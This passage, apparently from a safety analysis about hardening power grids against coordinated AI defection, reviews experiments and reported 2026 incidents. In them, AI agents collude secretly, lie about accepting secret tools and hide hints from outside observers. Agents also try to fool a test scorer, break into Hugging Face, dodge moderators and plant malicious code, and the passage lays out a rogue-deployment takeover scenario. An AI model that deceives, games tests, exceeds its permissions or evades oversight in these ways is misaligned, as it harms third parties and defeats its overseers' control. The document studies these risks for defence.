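Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% per opportunity, an agent has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred independent opportunities. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that low-stakes cheating "points to larger problems" where the stakes are higher. That is plausible for models that learned to pursue rewards by any available means. But a misaligned model that waits for a better opportunity could score very well on these tests, and a model that cheats on them would not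 necessarily try to shut down a power grid.

### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Different model families could still become misaligned for the same reason if developers rely on techniques that share weaknesses. In a tentative, theoretical comparison, Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models. One uses ratings from people, another uses ratings from an AI system, and the third has a weaker AI system supervise a stronger one.

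These three methods share almost all their weaknesses. Each could fail if models learned early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if good behaviour in training did not carry over to new situations. But ratings from people could fail once systems became too capable for people to judge, while the two methods that rely on AI supervision could fail if a sudden jump in capabilities left the supervising system too weak. AI systems could also collude to undermine ratings from other AI systems, but not ratings that come directly from people.

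Two companies that used these techniques could therefore both produce misaligned models without sharing code, but the models would act together only if something else, such as a war, caused them to.

Other techniques might fail in different circumstances. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Dung and Mai think debate could expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, but they think it would fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity, so collusion would not undermine it, but a model that had learned to deceive early enough might evade it. Using both techniques could cover most of the seven conditions, if developers can combine them.

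### Cooperation between isolated copies

Copies of a model might be able to cooperate with very little contact, because each can guess how the others will interpret a hint. *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) tested this with a game for two copies that shared no memory. One copy saw two words, learned which was the target and wrote a description of each. The other read the descriptions and had to name the target. The copies played each pair of words twice, with a different target each time, and the pair counted as a success only if the reader was right both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs.

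Seven models played the game with 300 word pairs. When the writer could say anything, five models succeeded on roughly 95–100% of pairs, and the other two on 80% and 69%. This version was easy because the writer could just state which word was the target, and often did. When the writer had to avoid hints that an outsider would notice, six of the models succeeded on between 9% and 65% of pairs, and some of their failures occurred because they reached the output limit before finishing. But Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 96%, or 92% after the researchers counted every trial with an obvious hint as a failure.

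Three models from different families also played with each other on 30 pairs under the same restriction. Success ranged from 40% to 83%, depending on which model wrote and which read, and averaged 62%. Each model scored 100% with its own copies, but only because the researchers had picked pairs on which all three had already succeeded with copies of themselves. The experiment therefore exaggerates the advantage of copies, and 30 pairs is a small sample.

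Even a modest advantage could matter for a plan that needs many messages. If success on each pair of words were independent, ten hints in a row would all get through about 66% of the time at Gemini 3.1 Pro's 92%, and about 9% of the time at the average for different families. Differences between model families would then be a serious obstacle to a complicated secret plan, but a much smaller one to a single signal to begin.

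The game measures whether copies of a model can cooperate, not whether they tend to. Both copies were told the rules, that they were on the same side and that a hint was coming. An AI controller would first have to suspect that a message contained a hint, and would then need a reason to act on it.

### Focal points and similar choices

People who can't communicate may still coordinate by choosing a focal point, an option each expects the others to choose because it stands out. Copies of an AI model may find such options more easily than people do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model began building a computer game at the same moment. Each had to name its own code branch, and 18 chose the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first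 story the same title.

Eighteen out of thirty (60%) matched, although nobody had asked these agents to match and matching names were a nuisance. In the earlier example of ten plant controllers, a controller joined an attack when it gave each of the others a 70% chance of joining, but not when it gave them 60%. Naming code is very different from attacking a grid, but the result suggests that copies might not need to be much more alike than they already are to act together without communicating.

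Copies can also make the same bad choice. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain by betraying the other. Although the agents could talk to each other, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which reduced their rewards. This is some evidence against the theory that copies would use their own decision to predict what the others will do, because copies that reasoned that way should have kept cooperating. In another experiment, agents with no way to coordinate had to share a computer system of limited capacity, and in one run the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million job requests.

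It therefore seems easier for copies to do the same thing than to divide up a task. For example, ten controllers could all trip their plants at the evening peak by acting identically, but they would have to act differently from one another if the attack required some of them to wait, or to strike different targets in a particular order.

These experiments gave the agents nearly identical starting points and used only Anthropic's models. Anthropic expects agents in real jobs to behave less alike because their backgrounds will differ, but still more alike than people would in the same situation.

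### How well agents cooperate on instruction

Even when people tell agents to work together, the results are mixed. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. All the games were bad. In the groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but added few of them to the finished product because the changes often conflicted. Agents running on the later Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by working in separate files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, worked in the same files and still got most of their changes accepted.

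Agents also struggle to combine what they know. In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something that favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time over 400 trials. Groups running on other models were right 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A joint attack on a grid could fail in the same way if only one controller knew that a backup line was running and the others ignored that information.

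Cooperation worked better when agents did not depend on each other's work. Anthropic gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The group found 266, while agents working separately found 21, but the group used about four times as much text. The separate agents also had to search only particular parts of the code, and about half of the group's finds were outside those parts. Within them, the two methods were about equally efficient. The group also specialised and built its own tools, and Anthropic expects this approach to become the more effective one.

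For now, noisy execution and poor coordination would probably weaken a complicated joint attack. But the difference between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5, or between Mythos 5 and the other models, suggests that defenders should not count on these weaknesses for long.

### Whether agents accept an offer to collude

The ability to cooperate matters less if AI systems refuse to join a plot. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) gave agents a chance to collude in two competitive games, one of bluffing with cards and one of collecting apples from an orchard that the players must help maintain. An agent could accept a private channel to another player or secret advice for the two of them. The offer described these tools as secret and unfair to the other players, and agents could refuse without penalty. The chosen partner also had to agree.

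Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The four smallest accepted each tool all 500 times it was offered. In the card game, small models that used the channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, compared with 98% without it, because they had mostly agreed not to challenge each other. Their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game.

Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but their refusals depended on the wording. When the offer kept the secrecy but left out the language about unfairness, Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the advice 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the advice 90% of the time. Warnings made models less likely to accept. When the offer raised ethical concerns, the larger models mostly refused, but Mixtral still accepted the secret advice about half the time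 if the offer also mentioned penalties.

Newer models were just as sensitive to wording. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 all accepted the neutrally worded channel in every trial. When the channel was offered as an unfair advantage, Opus 5 still accepted every time, the two OpenAI models accepted at most 10% of the time, and Sonnet 5 always refused. Sonnet 5 also refused the neutral version if the offer mentioned an outside evaluator, even when told that the evaluator could not see its decision.

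Many models gave the same answer every time they received the same offer, but gave the opposite answer when a few words changed. Copies of a model might therefore nearly all make the same choice when they receive the same message, but could make different choices if their instructions differ slightly. A developer who finds that no copy accepts one wording of an offer has learned little about how the copies would respond to another.

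Refusals also protected the other players. GPT-4.1 always accepted the secret advice, but it chose Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 turned down every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's attempts produced an alliance. But refusing is weaker protection than warning somebody. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the OpenAI swarm involved in the Hugging Face breach.

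Asking the agents afterwards may not help either. Zeng and Rudzicz asked the four newer models to report whether they had accepted a tool. In 72 of 456 reports about the secret tools, the model falsely denied accepting one, almost always after learning that the observer could not check the record. Opus 5 never lied about this.

One limitation of the experiment is that players in a bluffing game may consider secret alliances part of normal play. Most of the agents also had instructions to maximise their points. Without those instructions, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret advice fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel, and the results for the eight models with publicly available weights did not change. In every case, the researchers suggested the collusion and supplied the means, so the high rates show how readily models accept an invitation to collude, but not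 how often they would propose it themselves.

### Collusion that nobody suggested

Simulated markets provide better evidence of what agents do unprompted. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses. Each of the 20 simulations covered a year and usually involved four agents, and 13 models took part overall. The instructions told the agents to make a profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited deception or collusion.

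A language model classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, and every simulation contained some. About two thirds of the misaligned emails contained false claims, many of which could have been errors. About a fifth, or between 2% and 3% of all emails, involved collusion, such as a proposal to fix the price of snacks. This rate is far lower than in the experiment where researchers offered the agents a secret tool, though the two settings are too different for an exact comparison.

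Agents were also more likely to send a misaligned email to a recipient that had recently sent them one. The odds were 1.65 times higher, which would raise a 12% chance of misalignment to about 18%. Misalignment became less common over the simulated year, although Li and colleagues had expected it to increase. They did not experimentally change the emails, so the study cannot establish that one misaligned email caused the next.

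Models were not clearly more likely to send misaligned emails to models from the same company. In the main estimate, the odds were 12% higher, but the data were compatible with anything from 26% lower to 68% higher. When a GPT model classified the emails, the odds were 71% higher, and the difference was statistically significant. Li and colleagues treat the question as unresolved. They also found much larger differences between models from the same company than between company averages, so two versions from one developer may behave differently despite their shared name. However, some models sent very few emails, and the researchers checked the classifier against only 50 emails labelled by one person. It missed nearly half of those the person considered misaligned.

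Price-fixing appears more readily when the profits from it are obvious. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each had the same costs and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list, much as sellers at the German petrol stations could coordinate by reacting to prices. Cutting private channels will therefore not prevent coordination if the systems can see each other's actions, as plant controllers can when the grid's frequency drops.

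These agents all ran on Anthropic's models and had identical costs, which made it easy to find a price that suited everyone. Their collusion may be fragile in less uniform markets. According to Li and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues (2026) found that collusion among pricing agents weakens with the variety typical of real deployments. That supports the view that mixing models and circumstances makes joint action harder. But a price agreement lasts only if the agents repeatedly resist the temptation to undercut each other, while an attack on a grid may need the systems to cooperate only once.

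### What copies do when their instructions conflict

Copies of one model can also come to work against each other. Anthropic gave three instances of the same model access to one program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At the start, none had any information about the others. The researchers ran 120 episodes of up to four hours each for every model they tested.

Instances of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began sabotaging each other's work. Some shut down their rivals' programs or locked them out of the system, while others gave up. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never reached a settlement. This is the best evidence so far that instances of the same model don't necessarily share a goal. If two power companies gave copies of a controller opposing instructions, the copies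 might obstruct each other even if both had become willing to harm people.

But with Mythos 5, the newest model in the experiment, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, sometimes after one instance had locked out the others and then let them back in. In several cases, the instances held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. Because the losers abandoned their instructions, the instances solved the kind of bargaining problem that might keep misaligned systems apart.

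That is worrying if the same skill would help misaligned systems agree on an attack. However, many of the truces were what people would want, because the instances apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to settle the matter. A model good at making peace with other AI systems may also be good at recognising when it should stop and ask. Anthropic found that more capable models were not always more cooperative, and some used force sooner.

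The conflict came from contradictory instructions, since the program could end up in only one language. Misaligned systems might have goals that are easier to reconcile. They might also have conflicts that no contest could settle, because a system that cares only about its own aim has less reason to accept defeat than one that has lost a programming test.

### How misaligned ideas spread

AI systems that start with different goals could come to share one if ideas spread between them. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them an ideology to promote. The ideologies included concern for whales, AI welfare, the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over people. They used an automated search to find instructions that made the first agent persuasive. They counted another agent as converted only if it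 clearly advocated the idea in its own memory file, which would survive when the rest of its context was wiped.

The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash. In one case, the agents stopped working on their project and began examining the system that contained them. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt the belief. The harmful ideologies generally spread less well than the harmless ones, and agents with no existing task or identity were easier to convert. Adding a short warning about such ideas to an agent's instructions almost completely stopped the spread.

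Mixing model families could therefore limit how far the ideas spread, as long as at least one family is resistant. The ideas also spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest. But the researchers had optimised the instructions for a network in which the first agent could contact everyone, so an idea adapted to a longer chain might spread further.

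Agents may also become harder to persuade to change course once enough of them agree. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that as an agent's exposure to a claim increases, its chance of adopting the claim rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. This resembles the tipping points in Granovetter's crowds. Beliefs spread further in networks of tightly connected clusters, and removing an established belief was harder than preventing it. The simplest protection was to give the agents an opposing belief beforehand, which could stop them from accepting the claim.

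In both experiments, researchers deliberately introduced the idea to the group. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the risk real but limited at present, because the ideas that spread took some effort to create and often failed when the model or the set-up changed. They expect larger and more capable groups of agents to give such ideas more chances to evolve. A defender who relies on a warning would also have to put it in every agent's instructions before the idea arrives, even for agents run by other companies.

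## Incidents in which AI agents coordinated without permission

In most of the experiments, researchers put the agents in touch with each other. In July 2026, however, agents at OpenAI found each other although the company meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest account of how they cooperated is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and recorded reasoning.

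### How isolated agents found each other

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by using a particular flaw in a program. The test's makers estimate that in 30–40% of the programs, the flaw cannot be used to reach the flag, so agents given those programs could not pass honestly.

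The agents had separate workspaces but downloaded software from the same internal store. One agent discovered that it could create folders in the store. Seven hours later, on the evening of 8 July, it had concluded that its task was impossible and noticed that other agents were using the store, so it used a folder name to ask them for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages as folder names, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Other agents had started a separate message board in the same store about five hours before this one began, but the agent that started this one didn't know about it. Agents in the same situation had come up with the same idea separately, like the agents in Anthropic's experiment that chose the same name for their code.

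Within hours, the agents on the board worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent most of the next few days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have passed on the first day by submitting the flags they already had.

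Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so they were defecting. They did it to pass a test that OpenAI had set them, not to reach some distant goal of their own. They also coordinated by assigning jobs, asking each other to wait and sometimes dropping a plan when another agent objected. The impossible tasks were a shared trigger for the incident, which grew into a joint plan that the agents carried out imperfectly.

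### How many joined the attack

METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them took part, although some may have only briefly. Participation was about 20% until early on 11 July, when one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. After another agent confirmed that the method worked, hundreds switched to the attack within hours.

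A change of that size would greatly change the odds of an attack on the grid. If each of the ten plant controllers independently had a 20% chance of joining an attack that needed six of them, enough would join about 0.6% of the time. At 90%, enough would join 99.8% of the time. A measurement taken on 10 July of the agents' willingness to attack would have been badly wrong a day later.

News of a working method may explain the jump better than one of Granovetter's cascades, in which people join because others have. METR had AI agents sort the reasons that 100 attackers gave when they joined during the busiest hour, and an attacker could have more than one reason. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Only 25 were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping the others. How many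 others were joining did matter to some agents. One accepted that the attack was out of bounds but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The two explanations are hard to separate because the agents learned of the breakthrough and of each other's plans from the same board.

The 90% figure also describes an unusual group. The 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of all the agents in the test, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. Most of the others never found the board, so nobody knows what they would have done. The agents that found it had usually been looking for a way to cheat. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%. How many AI systems join an attack may therefore depend less on their average character than on how many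 are stuck in the same situation and can communicate with each other.

### Why agents worked for the group

The agents had different tasks, but their differing goals did little to protect Hugging Face. SC Media (2026) reported from a talk by OpenAI staff that the board was also open to agents running on different models and taking different tests. But most of the agents on the main board faced the same obstacle, the scorer they imagined, and one agent's success did not harm the others. They had nothing to divide among themselves, so the incident provides little evidence about whether systems with competing aims could reach an agreement.

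More surprisingly, METR did not notice the free-riding that theory would predict, in which agents leave the work to others. Some agents risked failing their own task to help the group. For example, an agent could shut down the program it was supposed to break into, to see whether a modified version would take its place. If none did, the agent would almost certainly fail its task, but the others would learn from the attempt. Coordinating agents appointed recruiters, which looked for agents running out of time and pressed them to volunteer.

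The volunteers' reasoning often resembled the joining rule, under which a system with little to lose needs less confidence that an attack will succeed. Many volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway because their records already contained a flag from the wrong source. One had a large budget left and worried about wasting it, but decided its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and the sacrifice was rational. Another agent put the benefit of its planned experiment at under 5% and the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20%, and cancelled it. A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of how it decides, but these agents at least sometimes weighed gains against losses.

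Training may explain some of the loyalty. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation says OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent's direction played an important role. If so, the same training that made the agents useful as a team also made them willing to take orders from strangers on a message board, and developers have strong commercial reasons to continue it.

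### How well they worked together

The agents did things that METR thinks a single agent probably could not have done, even in a long run. As their runs ended, some passed their notes to newer agents so the work could continue. For example, the agent that started the board gave its findings to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others.

The agents were also disorganised. The new coordinator complained of too many duplicate efforts. Agents could ask others to hold off from an action, but one noted that many were ignoring one such request. Another announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and went ahead when none replied. One agent used the timing of earlier restarts in the agents' workspaces to predict another wave of restarts and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the wave did not come when it expected.

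On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Within hours of noticing this coordination problem, some agents had found a partial remedy, which was to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. The signatures did not always help, since at least one agent seems to have acted on one without checking it.

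A few agents organised much of the work on the board. The new coordinator issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. It played only a minor part in directing the attack on Hugging Face, which had its own coordinators. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because some outside process shut them down. By early that morning, the attack's eleven most important coordinators were all gone, and activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply. It is impossible to tell how much of the fall came from losing the coordinators, because many ordinary participants disappeared too and the attack had produced little of use to the agents. By 13 July another agent was directing some of the remaining work, so losing the leaders had at most paused the coordination.

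The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, so their execution was unreliable even though nearly all of them were willing. Their worst error was a mistaken belief that the whole group shared and that more than a thousand agents failed to correct. They still did serious harm to Hugging Face. OpenAI says they ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody appears to have estimated the most damage they could have done. The agents were looking for information and not trying to destroy anything, so this incident doesn't show how far short of that maximum a hostile group would fall.

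### The warnings OpenAI missed

The board of 8 July replaced one that agents had started in May. The following sequence comes from OpenAI's account, with METR's dates for the later events.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for each other in the software store | OpenAI reports no response |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet, partly with help from the notes | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access |
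| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal network | Staff followed an alert to the board, but let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it stopped working | Staff found that agents had taken it over, and replaced it with a clean copy |
| 8 July | Built new boards | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 19–20 July | Had by then also broken into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI followed a new alert and identified its agents as the attackers |

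OpenAI had at least three warnings before the attack but did not adequately understand or act on them. Even after the outage, incident-response leaders did not know about the board or did not grasp its significance. Staff fixed the security flaws and restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were posting messages to each other again within about a day. OpenAI adds that the research model behind most of the attack had trained while the earlier board was available, so using a clean copy of the store removed the messages but not whatever the model had learned from them.

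OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until about a week after it ended, even though the agents made little effort to hide from people. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks and the scorer, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding human attention. They also sent tens of thousands of messages and caused an outage. A group of AI systems that tried to stay quiet would presumably have left fewer signs for defenders to notice.

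### Whether any agent refused or raised the alarm

Very few agents let ethical doubts change what they did. METR describes one that judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a private dataset, another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get around security.

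None of the agents warned anyone outside the group. METR used an AI model to search about 1,300 records for agents that had tried or thought about telling people, and found between three and six that had thought about it. Some decided that reporting was not their job. Others noted that they had no way to reach a person but did not try to find a way. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead.

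If 1% of agents were inclined to report, and each decided independently, the chance of no reports from 1,300 agents would be about two in a million. But nearly all of them ran on one model and had received the same kind of instructions, so the result is closer to a single observation of that model than to 1,300 separate ones. It still weakens the hope that copies of a misaligned model will inform on each other. Some agents might have reported if they had been given a way to contact people and told to use it, which developers could test fairly easily.

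### How far the figures apply elsewhere

OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, so it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking or the monitoring it uses for its products. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, and OpenAI says its product safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The agents' assigned work was also hacking, so a break-in may have been a smaller departure from their task than it would be for an AI system that balances a power grid.

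About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI developed both, so the incident is evidence about joint action within one model family, not about whether systems from rival developers would act together.

METR could investigate only part of what happened. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records METR read came from the last week of that period. The investigation did not cover later intrusions into OpenAI's systems or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, but METR says it notes every removal that was important to its conclusions.

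The records were so long that METR left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The counts of attackers and of their motives come from this analysis. METR checked its coverage by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to whoever sent them, and it found the exact action behind 93. The broad picture is probably sound, but the smaller figures could be quite inaccurate.

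### Mythos 5 and the German wiki

Two other incidents from the same summer suggest that this was not limited to one test. From 25 to 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

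Coordination played a smaller part here than at OpenAI. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so agents can cooperate this way without running at the same time. The same line of activity included attempts to plant instructions that would trick other people's AI systems into running harmful code, so the offer to help agents on the same challenge did not extend to AI systems in general.

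AISI discovered the problem three days after it began and stopped the tests within about an hour. It had deliberately given its agents internet access, and it is unsure how far they understood that they were dealing with real people. As at OpenAI, the developers' filters were off and some agents wrongly believed that no permitted solution existed. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so impossible tasks cannot fully explain the behaviour.

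The other incident took place on DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers. Reuters reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to it, and Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names the agents had given themselves. The number of agents could be quite different, because one agent can use several names. The agents shared test answers and ways to get around restrictions. An OpenAI spokesperson said the activity was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face.

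The programmer Simon Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. A moderator noticed them on 2 June and removed them as spam, but agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When the agents worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Business Today reports that the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI ended the runs, and resumed briefly at the start of July.

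The moderator saw the problem within ten days but had no reason to think it was more than spam. Independent researchers recognised what it was only in late August, while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. Reuters later reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten more sites in the same way, and one of the researchers cautioned that all such estimates were incomplete. Known incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often agents coordinate without permission.

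### Two readings of the summer

Anderson argues that these incidents reveal a danger that most accounts of AI takeover leave out. The OpenAI agents tended to misbehave in one kind of situation, and because nearly all of them were copies of one model, many misbehaved at once without needing a hidden goal. Takeover accounts usually feature schemers instead, which keep a hidden goal in every situation and wait for a chance to act on it.

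Anderson describes two ways this could happen to a large group. In agent-to-agent spread, a misaligned idea or behaviour passes from one system to the next. In environment-to-agent spread, many systems use the same thing, such as a company's code base or a popular website, and something in it triggers misaligned behaviour in all of them. The Hugging Face attack seems to have involved both, since the impossible tasks led many agents separately to the shared store, and other agents then recruited them through the board. Anderson cautions that the strength of the spread is unclear, because agents already trying to cheat may have been easy to persuade.

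Anderson considers such correlated failures less risky than coordinated scheming, but thinks that developers and outside evaluators underestimate them. A developer might show that its model has no lasting hidden goal and conclude that a mass defection is very unlikely, but that argument would not have ruled out the events of July. Anderson also expects groups of rogue agents to drift towards more ambitious aims, partly because agents with ambitious aims need help more, and partly because the groups that survive each clean-up will be the most persistent. The evidence for this drift is mixed, since OpenAI's agents rebuilt their board but stayed focused on passing a test.

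Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, reached a more alarming conclusion in a personal assessment published the same week. Six months earlier, the publicly known cases of cheating had typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Cotra felt that the incident was more than halfway from those cases to a full AI takeover. The next step would be a rogue deployment, in which agents keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. Those agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and draw in each new model until they controlled its research. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the company's systems. Cotra thought agents would probably be capable of a rogue deployment within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

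There is a good case for taking this seriously. A lasting plot would require agents to recruit hundreds of others, hand work to successors and rebuild after a clean-up, and few people would have predicted that these agents would do all of this at such a scale. Cotra also points out that the agents could easily have hidden more from people if they had been worried about people rather than the scorer, and then there might have been no clear warning.

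However, "more than halfway" is a judgement about severity, and there is no agreed scale for it. The remaining steps include the one with the least evidence, a lasting desire for control. These agents would have had no further use for Hugging Face once they had passed their test. Working together for a few days while nobody was watching closely is also much easier than deceiving a company for months, especially for a group that ignored its own holds. Most of what happened has a simpler explanation, which is that the agents were trying very hard to finish a task and other agents were useful for that.

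Anderson's reading is better supported because it assumes nothing beyond what the agents did. For the owner of a power grid, the difference between the two readings matters less than it seems, because controllers that all misbehave in the same emergency could cause a blackout without trying to take over. The difference matters more for testing. If the danger is a bad reaction to a particular kind of situation, developers can look for it by recreating such situations with many copies of a model. If Cotra is right about where agents are heading, later models may recognise those tests and behave well until the tests are over.

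## Which assumption to use when hardening infrastructure

Large power grid equipment can take years to arrive and then stays in use for decades, so a grid's owner has to choose an assumption now, before learning whether Cotra is right about later models. The evidence on how well AI systems would coordinate is thin and changes from month to month.

### Why long-lived equipment favours the worst case

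A large power transformer can last forty years, but an estimate of how well AI systems coordinate may be out of date within months. Within a few model releases, Anthropic's agents went from spoiling each other's code to working in the same files. Participation in the attack on Hugging Face jumped within hours. An owner who relies on attackers coordinating poorly is assuming that the models of the 2050s will share the weaknesses of today's. The worst case depends mainly on how the grid works and which equipment AI systems can reach. Both change more slowly, and the owner has a good deal of control over them.

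An owner who plans for the worst case also doesn't need to estimate how likely full coordination is. Nobody has measured how often instances of one model would defect together, so any estimate would be a guess.

Hardening infrastructure against AI systems also protects it against people. A breaker that staff can close by hand is useful whether a defecting AI controller, a foreign army or an angry employee opened it. Suppose a measure would prevent 60 units of loss in a large attack, and the owner puts the yearly chance of such an attack at 0.1% from AI systems and 0.4% from hostile states. The measure would then save an average of 0.06 units a year counting only AI attacks, and 0.3 counting both. It could be worth buying even if the owner thinks AI defection is very unlikely.

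### What planning for the worst leaves out

An owner who assumes the worst case has no clear point at which to stop spending. If the attacker has no limits, there is always another substation to protect, and the owner would pay as much to prevent a disaster with a one in ten million chance of happening as one with a one in ten chance. In the extreme case, where defecting systems could defeat every safeguard, the loss would be the same whatever the owner bought, so there would be no reason to buy anything.

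Hardening may also be the wrong way to spend the money. Bier and Gutfraind suggest that defenders should consider deterrence or a better emergency response when an attacker can easily switch targets. They also cite research by Haphuriwat and Bier in which protecting a whole country, such as through border security, sometimes did more than hardening individual sites. For AI controllers, a comparable measure might be a single switch that disconnects all of them.

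An attack large enough to hit everything removes part of this difficulty. When Bier and Gutfraind let the attacker strike all ten cities in their example at once, protection saved about 88% of the value on average, whether the attacker chose targets well or at random. If AI systems already run every plant, how many of them join an attack may therefore matter more than how well they choose targets.

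A more serious objection is that the worst-case assumption makes some useful measures look worthless. Monitoring gives a warning if some systems move early, and a second model family keeps some plants running if the families do not act together. Neither measure helps if all the systems attack at once. An owner who followed the assumption strictly would cancel both to save money, although they also protect against bad updates, which are probably much more likely than a plot.

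### A manual fallback or a second model

Suppose the owner can afford only one of two equally priced measures. The first is a manual fallback, which consists of the switches, staff and training that let people run the plants without AI. The second is to run different plants on unrelated model families. The losses below are invented, and 100 is the loss if every AI system at the plants joins a perfect attack.

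| Measure | Loss under full coordination | Expected loss under partial coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 60 |
| Manual fallback | 40 | 24 |
| Unrelated models | 100 | 20 |

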